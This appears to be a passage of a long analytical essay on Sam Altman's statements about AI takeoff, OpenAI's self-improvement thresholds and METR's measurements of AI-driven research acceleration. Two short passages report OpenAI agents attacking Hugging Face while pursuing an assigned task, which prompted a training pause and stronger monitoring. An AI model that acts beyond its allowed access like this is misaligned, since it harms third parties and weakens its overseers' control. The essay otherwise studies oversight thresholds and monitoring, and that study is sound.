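If ability doubles every *d* months, it will rise by its entire current level over the next *d* months, after rising by half that amount over the previous *d*. The next rise is always twice the last one, whether the doubling time is ten years or one month, so the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point. A smooth curve has no sudden jump, but the length of the takeoff depends on the doubling time, which Altman did not give.

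A takeoff could also be faster than he originally thought because the doubling time is constant but shorter than he had assumed, or because it keeps shrinking as AI takes over more of the research. In the second case, the curve is steeper than any exponential. In 2015 he called progress in machine intelligence "a double exponential function", which, taken literally, means a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The 2025 essay describes a plain exponential but also says the rate of progress "will keep accelerating". That is true of a plain exponential if "rate" means the amount gained each year, but not if it means the percentage gained. These distinctions depend on how ability is measured, and because it has no natural unit, the same progress can be exponential on one researcher's scale and linear on another's.

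Altman expected people to acclimatise to the takeoff, and thought living through it would be gentle, feeling "impressive but manageable". But he did not expect the change itself to be slow. He imagined the world finishing high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next. Commentators, however, often took "gentle" to mean slow. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, for instance, describes the essay as an argument that superintelligence would emerge slowly enough for people to acclimatise.

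The essay also put the start of takeoff earlier. In 2023 Altman had used "takeoff" to mean the progress from the first AGI to its more powerful successors, as Bostrom does. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started, yet eight months later he still described AGI as close rather than already here. A takeoff that begins before AGI makes sense only on a measure like Davidson's, which starts when AI can do a good part of cognitive work.

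In October 2025 Altman talked to Erik Torenberg on *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready* quotes the line that drew attention: "AGI will come, it will go whooshing by." Altman meant that the milestone would pass and the world would change less than people expected, though out of context the line sounds like a prediction of great speed. "It won't actually be the singularity," he said, even if the AI was "doing kind of crazy AI research".

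That last clause is relevant to the argument people later found in his New Delhi remarks. Four months before Express Adda, Altman was already picturing AI that did AI research, and he expected society to experience it as continuous. The quoted lines fit either the view that AI's abilities would climb steeply while people adapted, or the view that automated research would not speed things up much.

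### What "originally" refers to

In February 2026, Altman said the takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought, but he had already announced a similar change of mind thirteen months earlier. How much of the February remark was new depends on what time he meant by "originally".

In New Delhi, Altman was probably comparing his current view with the one he held around 2023, when OpenAI hoped for a slow takeoff and he likened GPT-4 to the first computers. He used the same baseline in January 2025, when he spoke of "a couple of years" before. He is unlikely to have meant his 2015 view, since he had already allowed then for progress that went vertical, and nothing is faster than that. If he did mean 2023, the New Delhi remark mostly told a new audience about a change of view he had already described.

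The stronger possibility is that he was shortening his January 2025 estimate of "a small number of years". According to VibeCodeHQ, he said "Given what I *now* expect to be a faster takeoff", and the "now" sounds like a recent change of view. But his dates don't support this reading. He called AGI "pretty close" and put superintelligence a few years off, so the gap between them is a few years at most, which matches his earlier estimate.

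Altman may instead have meant the current pace of progress, not the gap after AGI. People at AI companies sometimes use "takeoff" this way. In the sentence just before the takeoff remark, he talked about extremely capable models arriving soon, and he later said that the models had become much better around the turn of the year. If he meant it this way, "originally" might refer to some point in 2025, and he was saying that progress over the winter had been faster than planned. His step to superintelligence would still make sense, since faster progress now brings every later milestone closer.

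The 2023 baseline seems the most likely, though the winter's progress may be why the subject was on his mind. If so, Altman's view did change, but much of that change happened before 2026, so the New Delhi remark isn't evidence of a particular event inside OpenAI that February.

Either way, he now expected an outcome that his company had once ranked as less safe. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI preferred a slow takeoff because it would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make powerful AI safe. A short timeline with a fast takeoff gives them little time before or after AGI, which is a good reason to find the prospect "stressful and anxiety-inducing". OpenAI also wrote that AGI developers might need to agree to slow down at critical moments. Altman did not raise this in his quoted answers in New Delhi, though he would call for limits from September 2026.

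### "Somehow in the takeoff"

Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Altman at the company's annual conference in late April. Collison said Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, which made the day of the interview day 119 (transcript, *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026). Altman replied, "It does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff," and called day 119 a reasonable enough guess.

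Altman's reasons were partly that the models had become really good around the new year, especially at coding, and partly that every week now felt a little different from the one before. He said several companies had crossed that threshold at about the same time, though he couldn't fully explain why. But he also put Codex only about 10% of the way to where he wanted it for work other than coding. This suggests that the takeoff was mainly in programming, although the figure is a rough remark about one product, not an estimate of the share of the world's tasks AI can do.

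Altman also changed his start date for the takeoff, saying in June 2025 that it had already started but in April 2026 being willing to date it from January 2026. In a discussion OpenAI hosted, also in April, a speaker identified in the transcript only by number put the idea more cautiously. The speaker said that progress was still accelerating and that "this won't be a one-time thing", and expected powerful models to arrive over the next few years, but acknowledged that the company might hit a wall.

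In July Altman went further, telling the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He meant a transformation that begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal, whereas the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, meant an unmistakable break after which nobody could predict technological progress. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group objected that the word would apply only once AI set its own goals and sustained itself. The OpenAI models that had just attacked the AI platform Hugging Face were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

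In a Chinese-language transcript of the podcast, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman qualifies the idea of a faster takeoff. He describes a continuing exponential with no single tipping point, though he also thinks this is a decisive period in which the curve could go in very different directions. If there is no tipping point, no observation can fix the date when the takeoff began. Altman could pick June 2025, January 2026 or July 2026 with equal justification, and he has more or less picked all three.

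| Date | Altman's words | Sense of "takeoff" they fit best |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | slower is "easier to make safe" | Bostrom's, as a preference |
| December 2024 | "a long continuation" | Bostrom's, length unstated |
| January 2025 | "a small number of years rather than a decade" | Bostrom's, moderate |
| June 2025 | "the takeoff has started" | Davidson's, since AGI had not arrived |
| October 2025 | AGI will "go whooshing by" | None; it concerns how society experiences AGI |
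| February 2026 | "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" | Bostrom's if he meant the gap after AGI, Davidson's if he meant current progress |
| April 2026 | "somehow in the takeoff" | Davidson's, loosely |
| July 2026 | "in the singularity" | None with a measurable start |

None of these statements fits Christiano's test. World output was not growing at close to 19% a year in 2026, and Altman did not claim that it was.

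### Fast ability, slow economy

The difference between ability and economic output also explains how Altman could predict both a faster takeoff and slower social change within the same hour at Express Adda. His remark about society's inertia was about when people and firms will reorganise around AI, not what AI can do. NE Herald reported that he still expected the change to be huge in the end.

As an example of inertia, he described a large company that had told him the day before that it planned to spend 2026 on AI strategy, 2027 on getting the organisation ready and 2028 on deployment. According to VibeCodeHQ, Altman thought this might suit an ordinary software migration but would be "a catastrophic mistake" for AI. If his forecasts were right, the company would finish deployment at about the time early superintelligence arrived. He expected less drastic change in India's IT industry. NDTV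 reported him as saying that programmers would work "at a higher level of abstraction" and produce far more code.

Altman has not always stressed how slowly people adopt new technology. On *The Tonight Show* in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he worried about the rate of change and said of ChatGPT that "no other technology has ever been adopted by the world this fast". This is compatible with inertia, because a user count includes anyone who has started using a chatbot, which takes a minute, while rebuilding a hospital's billing department around one takes years.

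During 2026 Altman began to cite inertia as the reason some of his forecasts had been wrong. At a conference in Sydney in May, he said he had expected AI to eliminate far more entry-level white-collar jobs after ChatGPT's launch and was "delighted to be wrong", according to IANS's *AI won't trigger 'jobs apocalypse' after all*. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected software businesses to lose ground quickly to new competitors. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower", he said in the passage Gizmodo quotes, "but I think it means we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

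In that last phrase, "timelines" means the dates by which AI changes the economy, so Altman was not retracting February's forecast. Senra had asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. In the same conversation, Altman said that the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and that this was about to flip, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He still expected the models' ability to rise steeply. The Next Web also notes that he gave no new dates and did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong.

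When AI fails to change an industry, Altman mostly blames habit and poor products, but the AI may also be worse at the job than its test results suggest. In a Chinese transcript of the Senra interview, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he also says that what limits him now is how little information the AI has about his situation. A better product might solve this by giving the model more of his messages and documents, or the model may lack the kind of long-term memory for which GPT-5 scored zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If memory is the trouble, part of what Altman calls inertia is a gap in ability, and the takeoff has further to go than he thinks.

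New companies offer a way to tell inertia from a real weakness in the models. They have no old habits or suppliers, so inertia should hardly slow them, but a weakness in the models would hold them back like everyone else. Altman gave an example on *Relentless* that points to inertia. He described a startup about two weeks old that had rebuilt an entire suite of office software for AI agents to use, which he would have considered a year's work not long before. But this is a single case from programming, where AI is strongest, and Altman sells the tools.

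Inertia could also help cause a fast takeoff, as Christiano defines it. If AI's ability keeps climbing while firms hesitate to adopt it, moderately capable AI may never double world output over four years. The first AI to transform the economy might then be far more capable than people, and its effects could come all at once. Altman concluded that inertia makes the transition smoother, which holds if ability levels off, since the economy then has time to catch up.

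The two takeoffs also affect each other. AI companies need revenue to pay for chips and power, so slow adoption by customers could eventually slow the development of new models. People at AI companies can also be slow to change how they work. Altman admitted to Senra that he still goes through his email looking for the least painful message to open, much as he has used a computer for twenty years, although Codex could do a lot of it for him. His own habit matters little to AI progress, but if OpenAI's researchers were as attached to their old ways of working, its models could be capable of speeding up research long before the research got any faster.

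## How AI was speeding up research inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers changed how they worked in 2026, but mostly after Altman spoke. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from 6 September, describes their use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and fix programs over many steps. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. Until June, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many hours as its people worked.

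In February, AI was helping with the research, but people still put in most of the hours. How much this sped up OpenAI's research depends on what counts as a speedup.

### Four things "accelerating research" can mean

A company that reports AI is speeding up its research may have any of these in mind:

- Faster coding: an engineer gets a program working in one hour instead of five.
- More output per researcher: each person finishes more experiments or projects in a year.
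- Faster overall progress: the company's models reach a given level of ability sooner.
- Autonomous research: AI chooses questions, runs experiments and interprets the results without people directing it.

Research acceleration, strictly defined, is the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress, and this is what matters for takeoff. Autonomy is separate from speed, since an AI could work alone but slowly, and a company could move fast while people still made every important decision.

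Faster coding speeds up a research project by less than it speeds up the coding itself. Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 40 on coding and 60 on everything else, such as choosing the question, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes coding five times faster, the 40 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 68 days, about 1.5 times as fast as before. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, about 1.7 times as fast as before.

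In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The 40% here is only an illustration, but the same limit applies to any share below 100%. After the fivefold speed-up, coding takes 8 of the 68 days, so an even better coding model could save at most those 8 days. OpenAI similarly wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

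The formula assumes that people go on doing the same project in the same way, and they may not. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of one, or build a tool for a question that wasn't worth a week of programming. Output could then rise to more than 1.7 times its earlier level. But researchers had judged that these extra experiments weren't worth the effort, so they will probably learn less from them, on average, than from the ones they were already running. Someone also has to check AI-written code, which adds to the other 60 days.

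Higher output per researcher also doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. If everyone at a company prepares twice as many experiments but the company has no more chips, half of the experiments wait in a queue. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which has little to do with how fast anyone codes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore treats AI's contribution to the inputs of research separately from any acceleration in what the models can do. To credit AI with faster progress, an analyst also has to estimate how much came from human researchers and how much from training compute. The gain shows up only once somebody has built the better model, so in February even Altman could have had only a partial view of what that winter's tools were doing for models still in development.

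### What GPT-5.3-Codex did for its own development

OpenAI's most detailed public account of AI helping its research was fifteen days old when Altman spoke. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the launch announcement of 5 February, describes the company's new coding model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself" and gives these examples.

| Stage | What Codex did | What people did |
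|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitored and debugged the training run, tracked patterns in it, analysed the quality of interactions and proposed fixes | Gave it these jobs, and compared the model's behaviour with that of earlier models using applications Codex had built |
| Harness (the software that connects the model to files and tools) | Helped to optimise and adapt it, found bugs in how it displayed context, and traced why it so seldom reused stored results | Noticed strange failures affecting users and had Codex look for the causes |
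| Deployment | Added and removed chips as user traffic changed | Ran the launch |
| Evaluation | Wrote simple text-matching programs to estimate how much work the model did per turn, ran them on all the logs from an early test, and reported the result | Asked the question in the first place |
| Data analysis | Helped to build new data pipelines and summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes | A data scientist built the pipelines with it and analysed the results alongside it |

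Help of this kind can save a lot of time. If a training run goes wrong on a Friday night and nobody notices until Monday, the company wastes a weekend of expensive computing. But several of the examples concern the product built around the model. Adding chips to handle a surge of customers, for instance, happens after the model exists, so it can't have helped create it.

In these examples, Codex did not choose the model's design or training goals, or decide whether OpenAI should release it. People started each piece of work. OpenAI also picked these successes for a product launch, and METR warns that reports of AI's research contributions lean towards successes and that the size of those contributions is hard to judge against the human effort involved. OpenAI wrote of a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams but gave no figure for the time saved.

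The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the model "was co-developed by the model itself". According to OpenAI, early versions of the model were already good enough for staff to use in improving the training of later versions. In its announcement, OpenAI also attributed the recent improvements in Codex to research projects that had run for months or years across the company.

The announcement often credits only "Codex", which is the name of OpenAI's coding product as well as part of the model's name. Some of the help may therefore have come from the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

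A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers have long used one version of a compiler to build the next, without calling it a co-developer. Codex did more than a compiler does, since it found faults and proposed repairs. But "co-developed" is still too strong, because it suggests a partner with a say in what to build.

The announcement is good evidence that AI sped up coding and debugging. It also makes it plausible that researchers got more done, at least those who used AI the most. OpenAI wrote that many of its researchers and engineers found their jobs "fundamentally different" from two months before. The announcement gives no evidence of how much sooner OpenAI's models improved as a result.

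### The intern and the automated researcher

In its October 2025 livestream, OpenAI aimed for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Information attributed the forecast to Pachocki, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, relying on Engadget, attributed it to Altman.

OpenAI announced in its September post that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

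This is a lower bar than one that circulated earlier. According to a published summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, an article based on an interview with Pachocki, the intern would work on its own on tasks of a few days. OpenAI's own figures show its agents falling short of that, even on much shorter tasks. Over the six months before the September post, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention.

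One could reply that human interns also need help. An intern whose supervisor steps in once a day is doing fine, and "under human direction" fairly describes the job. So OpenAI met its target by the definition it published in September, but there is weaker evidence that it built the more independent intern described in the summary of Heaven's article. Gear Live objects in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

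The most quoted number in the post is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counted each eight hours that an agent spent running as one agent-workday, so ten agents that each spend eight hours on the same bad idea add ten agent-workdays to the total and may produce nothing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrongly presented the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day people worked. eWeek more accurately describes it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

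The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output. In August it was at its highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal, and more chips would allow more experiments even if no one used an agent.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, the month before Express Adda, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and experiment monitoring, and researchers were asking for help less often in one of the main support channels. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. According to the post, people still set the priorities, judged which ideas to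 pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it expected overall progress to lag behind the measures of agent use. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. That delay had little to do with coding speed. In an essay that Kahn quotes, Pachocki predicted that AI progress would "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

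In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards its 2028 target, but descriptions of that target differ in how much freedom the AI would have. Tech Newsday wrote in February of a "fully autonomous AI researcher". OpenAI's September post describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision", and the company admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. According to the summary of Heaven's article, Pachocki did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, but he thought AI could transform research without reaching that level.

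### OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement

OpenAI has a formal scale for how far a model speeds up AI research. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) lists the abilities that OpenAI watches for because they could cause severe harm, and sets out the precautions each one requires. AI self-improvement is one of the three categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. It covers a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

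A model reaches the High threshold when its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls.

A model reaches the Critical threshold when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two signs is enough. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, which would have to take just four weeks. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The halt need not last long. OpenAI rated GPT-6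 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and released it in September 2026 with added protections.

The High threshold concerns output per researcher, while Critical concerns autonomous research or faster overall progress. By Amdahl's law, making research as a whole five times faster would require AI to reduce at least 80% of the work to nothing, or greatly speed up an even larger share. If coding is 40% of the work, AI that reduced coding time to nothing would make research about 1.7 times faster. A lab could therefore reach High through excellent engineering help and still be far from Critical.

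A lab could also progress three times as fast as in 2024 without crossing the Critical line, unless it had a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues for similar reasons that the threshold is too permissive, and notes that Anthropic had used a factor of two where OpenAI uses five. It also objects that OpenAI certifies itself and has not defined a "generational" improvement or "several months". It proposes instead a halt once models succeed half of the time at tasks that take a person two months, with an independent body doing the testing.

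The complaint about measurement is the strongest of these. OpenAI releases models in several sizes and at irregular intervals, so two honest analysts could disagree about whether one release is a generation ahead of another, and therefore about whether OpenAI had to stop.

### How OpenAI classed its models

| Model | Date of OpenAI's assessment | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Below High |
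| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Below High |

OpenAI publishes these ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out on the same day as the announcement that the model had been instrumental in creating itself. In it, OpenAI used two tests to rule out a High rating. In the first, the model had to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase, and it did about as well as the two models before it. In the second, it had to find the causes of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. It scored slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex, though with so few problems a small difference may be due to chance.

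These tests were less solid than the firm verdict suggests. OpenAI later replaced them, explaining in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that models were nearing the top score on the coding test and that some of the 20 problems had turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. An unsolvable problem lowers every model's score, so a low score is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. Comparing models is more reliable, and the comparison shows no leap from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex.

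In the same document, OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about self-improvement. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, whereas it thought it could for self-improvement. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* praised the cybersecurity decision on the principle that a model counts as High unless the company knows it isn't.

The newer tests, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were closer to real research. One used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, clearly more than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra could design and run training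 at the largest scale, where a mistake can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

OpenAI released this card three days before it announced that it had its research intern. The card and the announcement are compatible, since an intern who needs direction is less useful than a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the new rating.

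### The rating and Altman's claim

In February, OpenAI's formal position was that its newest coding model was not equivalent to giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer. Fifteen days later, according to The Decoder's paraphrase, Altman said AI was speeding up development so much that AGI was close. The rating is consistent with a real speed-up below the High threshold, but it does not support a speed-up large enough to bring AGI near by itself.

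Altman may have been thinking of models other than GPT-5.3-Codex, the one the system card covers. OpenAI was also training the unreleased model that had attempted the First Proof problems. If researchers were already using stronger models internally, the rating would understate the help they had. Nobody outside the company could check this at the time. According to OpenAI's later figures, agents in February were still running for fewer hours than people worked, which limits how much those models could have been doing.

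A High rating in self-improvement would have added almost nothing to OpenAI's duties under the framework, so avoiding obligations would have been a weak reason to keep the rating low while advertising the acceleration to customers. The framework requires the same standard of security controls for High in self-improvement as for High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both. A third High rating might, however, have attracted unwelcome attention.

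More fundamentally, the rating can't settle the matter because the High threshold is about a model's impact on researchers, while the tests measured how well the model performed assigned tasks on its own. In the February card, OpenAI restated the threshold as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer", which describes the model's skill but not how much anyone gains from it. Impact also depends on how much people use the model, so a mediocre model that hundreds of people use all day to watch their experiments may have more impact than a skilled one that few people use.

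GPT-6.2 Astra received a formal High rating in November, which the February model had not. By then, nine months after Altman's remark, agents were doing far more of the work. The rating still doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models improve, because a shortage of chips could hold back research even if every researcher had an excellent assistant.

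## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Altman gave no figure for the speed-up in his quoted remarks. When he spoke, the best-known experiment on AI and programming, run by METR, had found that AI tools made experienced developers slower. By November 2026, METR's investigation inside Anthropic and OpenAI's records of its own models provided evidence that AI progress had sped up, though it is harder to determine how much of that acceleration AI caused.

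### METR's trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers chose and described their own tasks in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, the programmers would have used AI mostly on the tasks it suits, and the trial would have compared easy tasks with hard ones.

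Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But they believed AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

The result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. Coding agents spread among open-source developers later that year, and in August METR began a second trial, which covered more than 800 tasks and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

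| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, the ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, the 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish a speed-up. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One said he avoided any task that would take him twenty hours but AI only two.

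Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It published this on 24 February, four days after Altman's interview.

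### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

A programmer who finishes a job with AI knows how long it took, but can only estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The trial measured that difference, and the result was far from what the programmers had estimated. OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale, because it can't compare itself with an identical company working without Codex. If its engineers all overestimate how much AI helps them, Altman won't be able to correct the error by asking more of them.

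People also tend to report how much faster they work, when the value of what they produce matters more. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of value rose only 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might, for example, use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

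Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, while METR's trial measured a slowdown around that time. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they came from different people doing different work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

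Company surveys had similar faults and were often smaller. Anthropic's surveys for the safety reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. A company may also have reasons to want a low estimate as well as a high one. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. METR's review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because of its size and wording, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

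Counting output avoids having to imagine a world without AI, but code written with AI may not be comparable to earlier code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher got done. His conclusion holds only if a line of AI-written code is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025, which is doubtful. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

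A large reported speed-up can be partly real even if people overestimate their time savings by as much as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial. Someone who reports a threefold speed-up is claiming to save about 67% of the time. Subtracting the trial's error of 40 percentage points leaves 27%, which means working about 1.4 times as fast. But METR measured that error for one set of tools and one group of programmers, and nobody knows whether it has grown along with the claimed speed-ups.

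### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement of research acceleration at an AI company is *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one of OpenAI's rivals. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

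METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

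Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale, because ability has no natural unit and a point on the index may not represent as much progress at 150 as at 120. The tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and the newest models were nearing the top score on many of the tests. Success on such tests can overstate how useful a model is. According to METR's *Notes* in March 2026, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test.

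### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR first considered the most obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic was training its models with more computing power. Training compute had already been growing, so it could explain a faster rise only if its growth had sped up. METR was confident that this was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

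METR relied on its judgment for the rest, guessing that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed more in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI's share of the increase is 0.8, so AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the speedup from AI alone would be 1.24 and 2.6.

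METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the speed-up came mainly from people working with AI.

The best public challenge to METR's attribution is a comment on the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's discussion thread. OpenAI's scores on the same index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit from reasoning training, a year or more after OpenAI.

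Other data support the first half of this argument. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, says the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So the pace of AI progress can nearly double without AI doing much of the research.

This is compatible with METR's account, since METR also thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. The disagreement is over what kept progress fast through 2026. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond the introduction of reasoning models, so a lasting speed-up at Anthropic doesn't prove that AI became the cause. METR may have had good evidence that it did, but any such evidence isn't public.

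Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a rival would benefit from knowing which methods worked. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work.

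Readers therefore have to trust METR on the point that matters most here. Its reputation depends on being right, which is a reason to trust it, but METR also relies on AI companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising the redactions. Its conclusion surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz adds that, from Anthropic's public models alone, someone could have argued that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump. The faster trend was clear only when unreleased models were included.

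### What a doubling implies about the researchers

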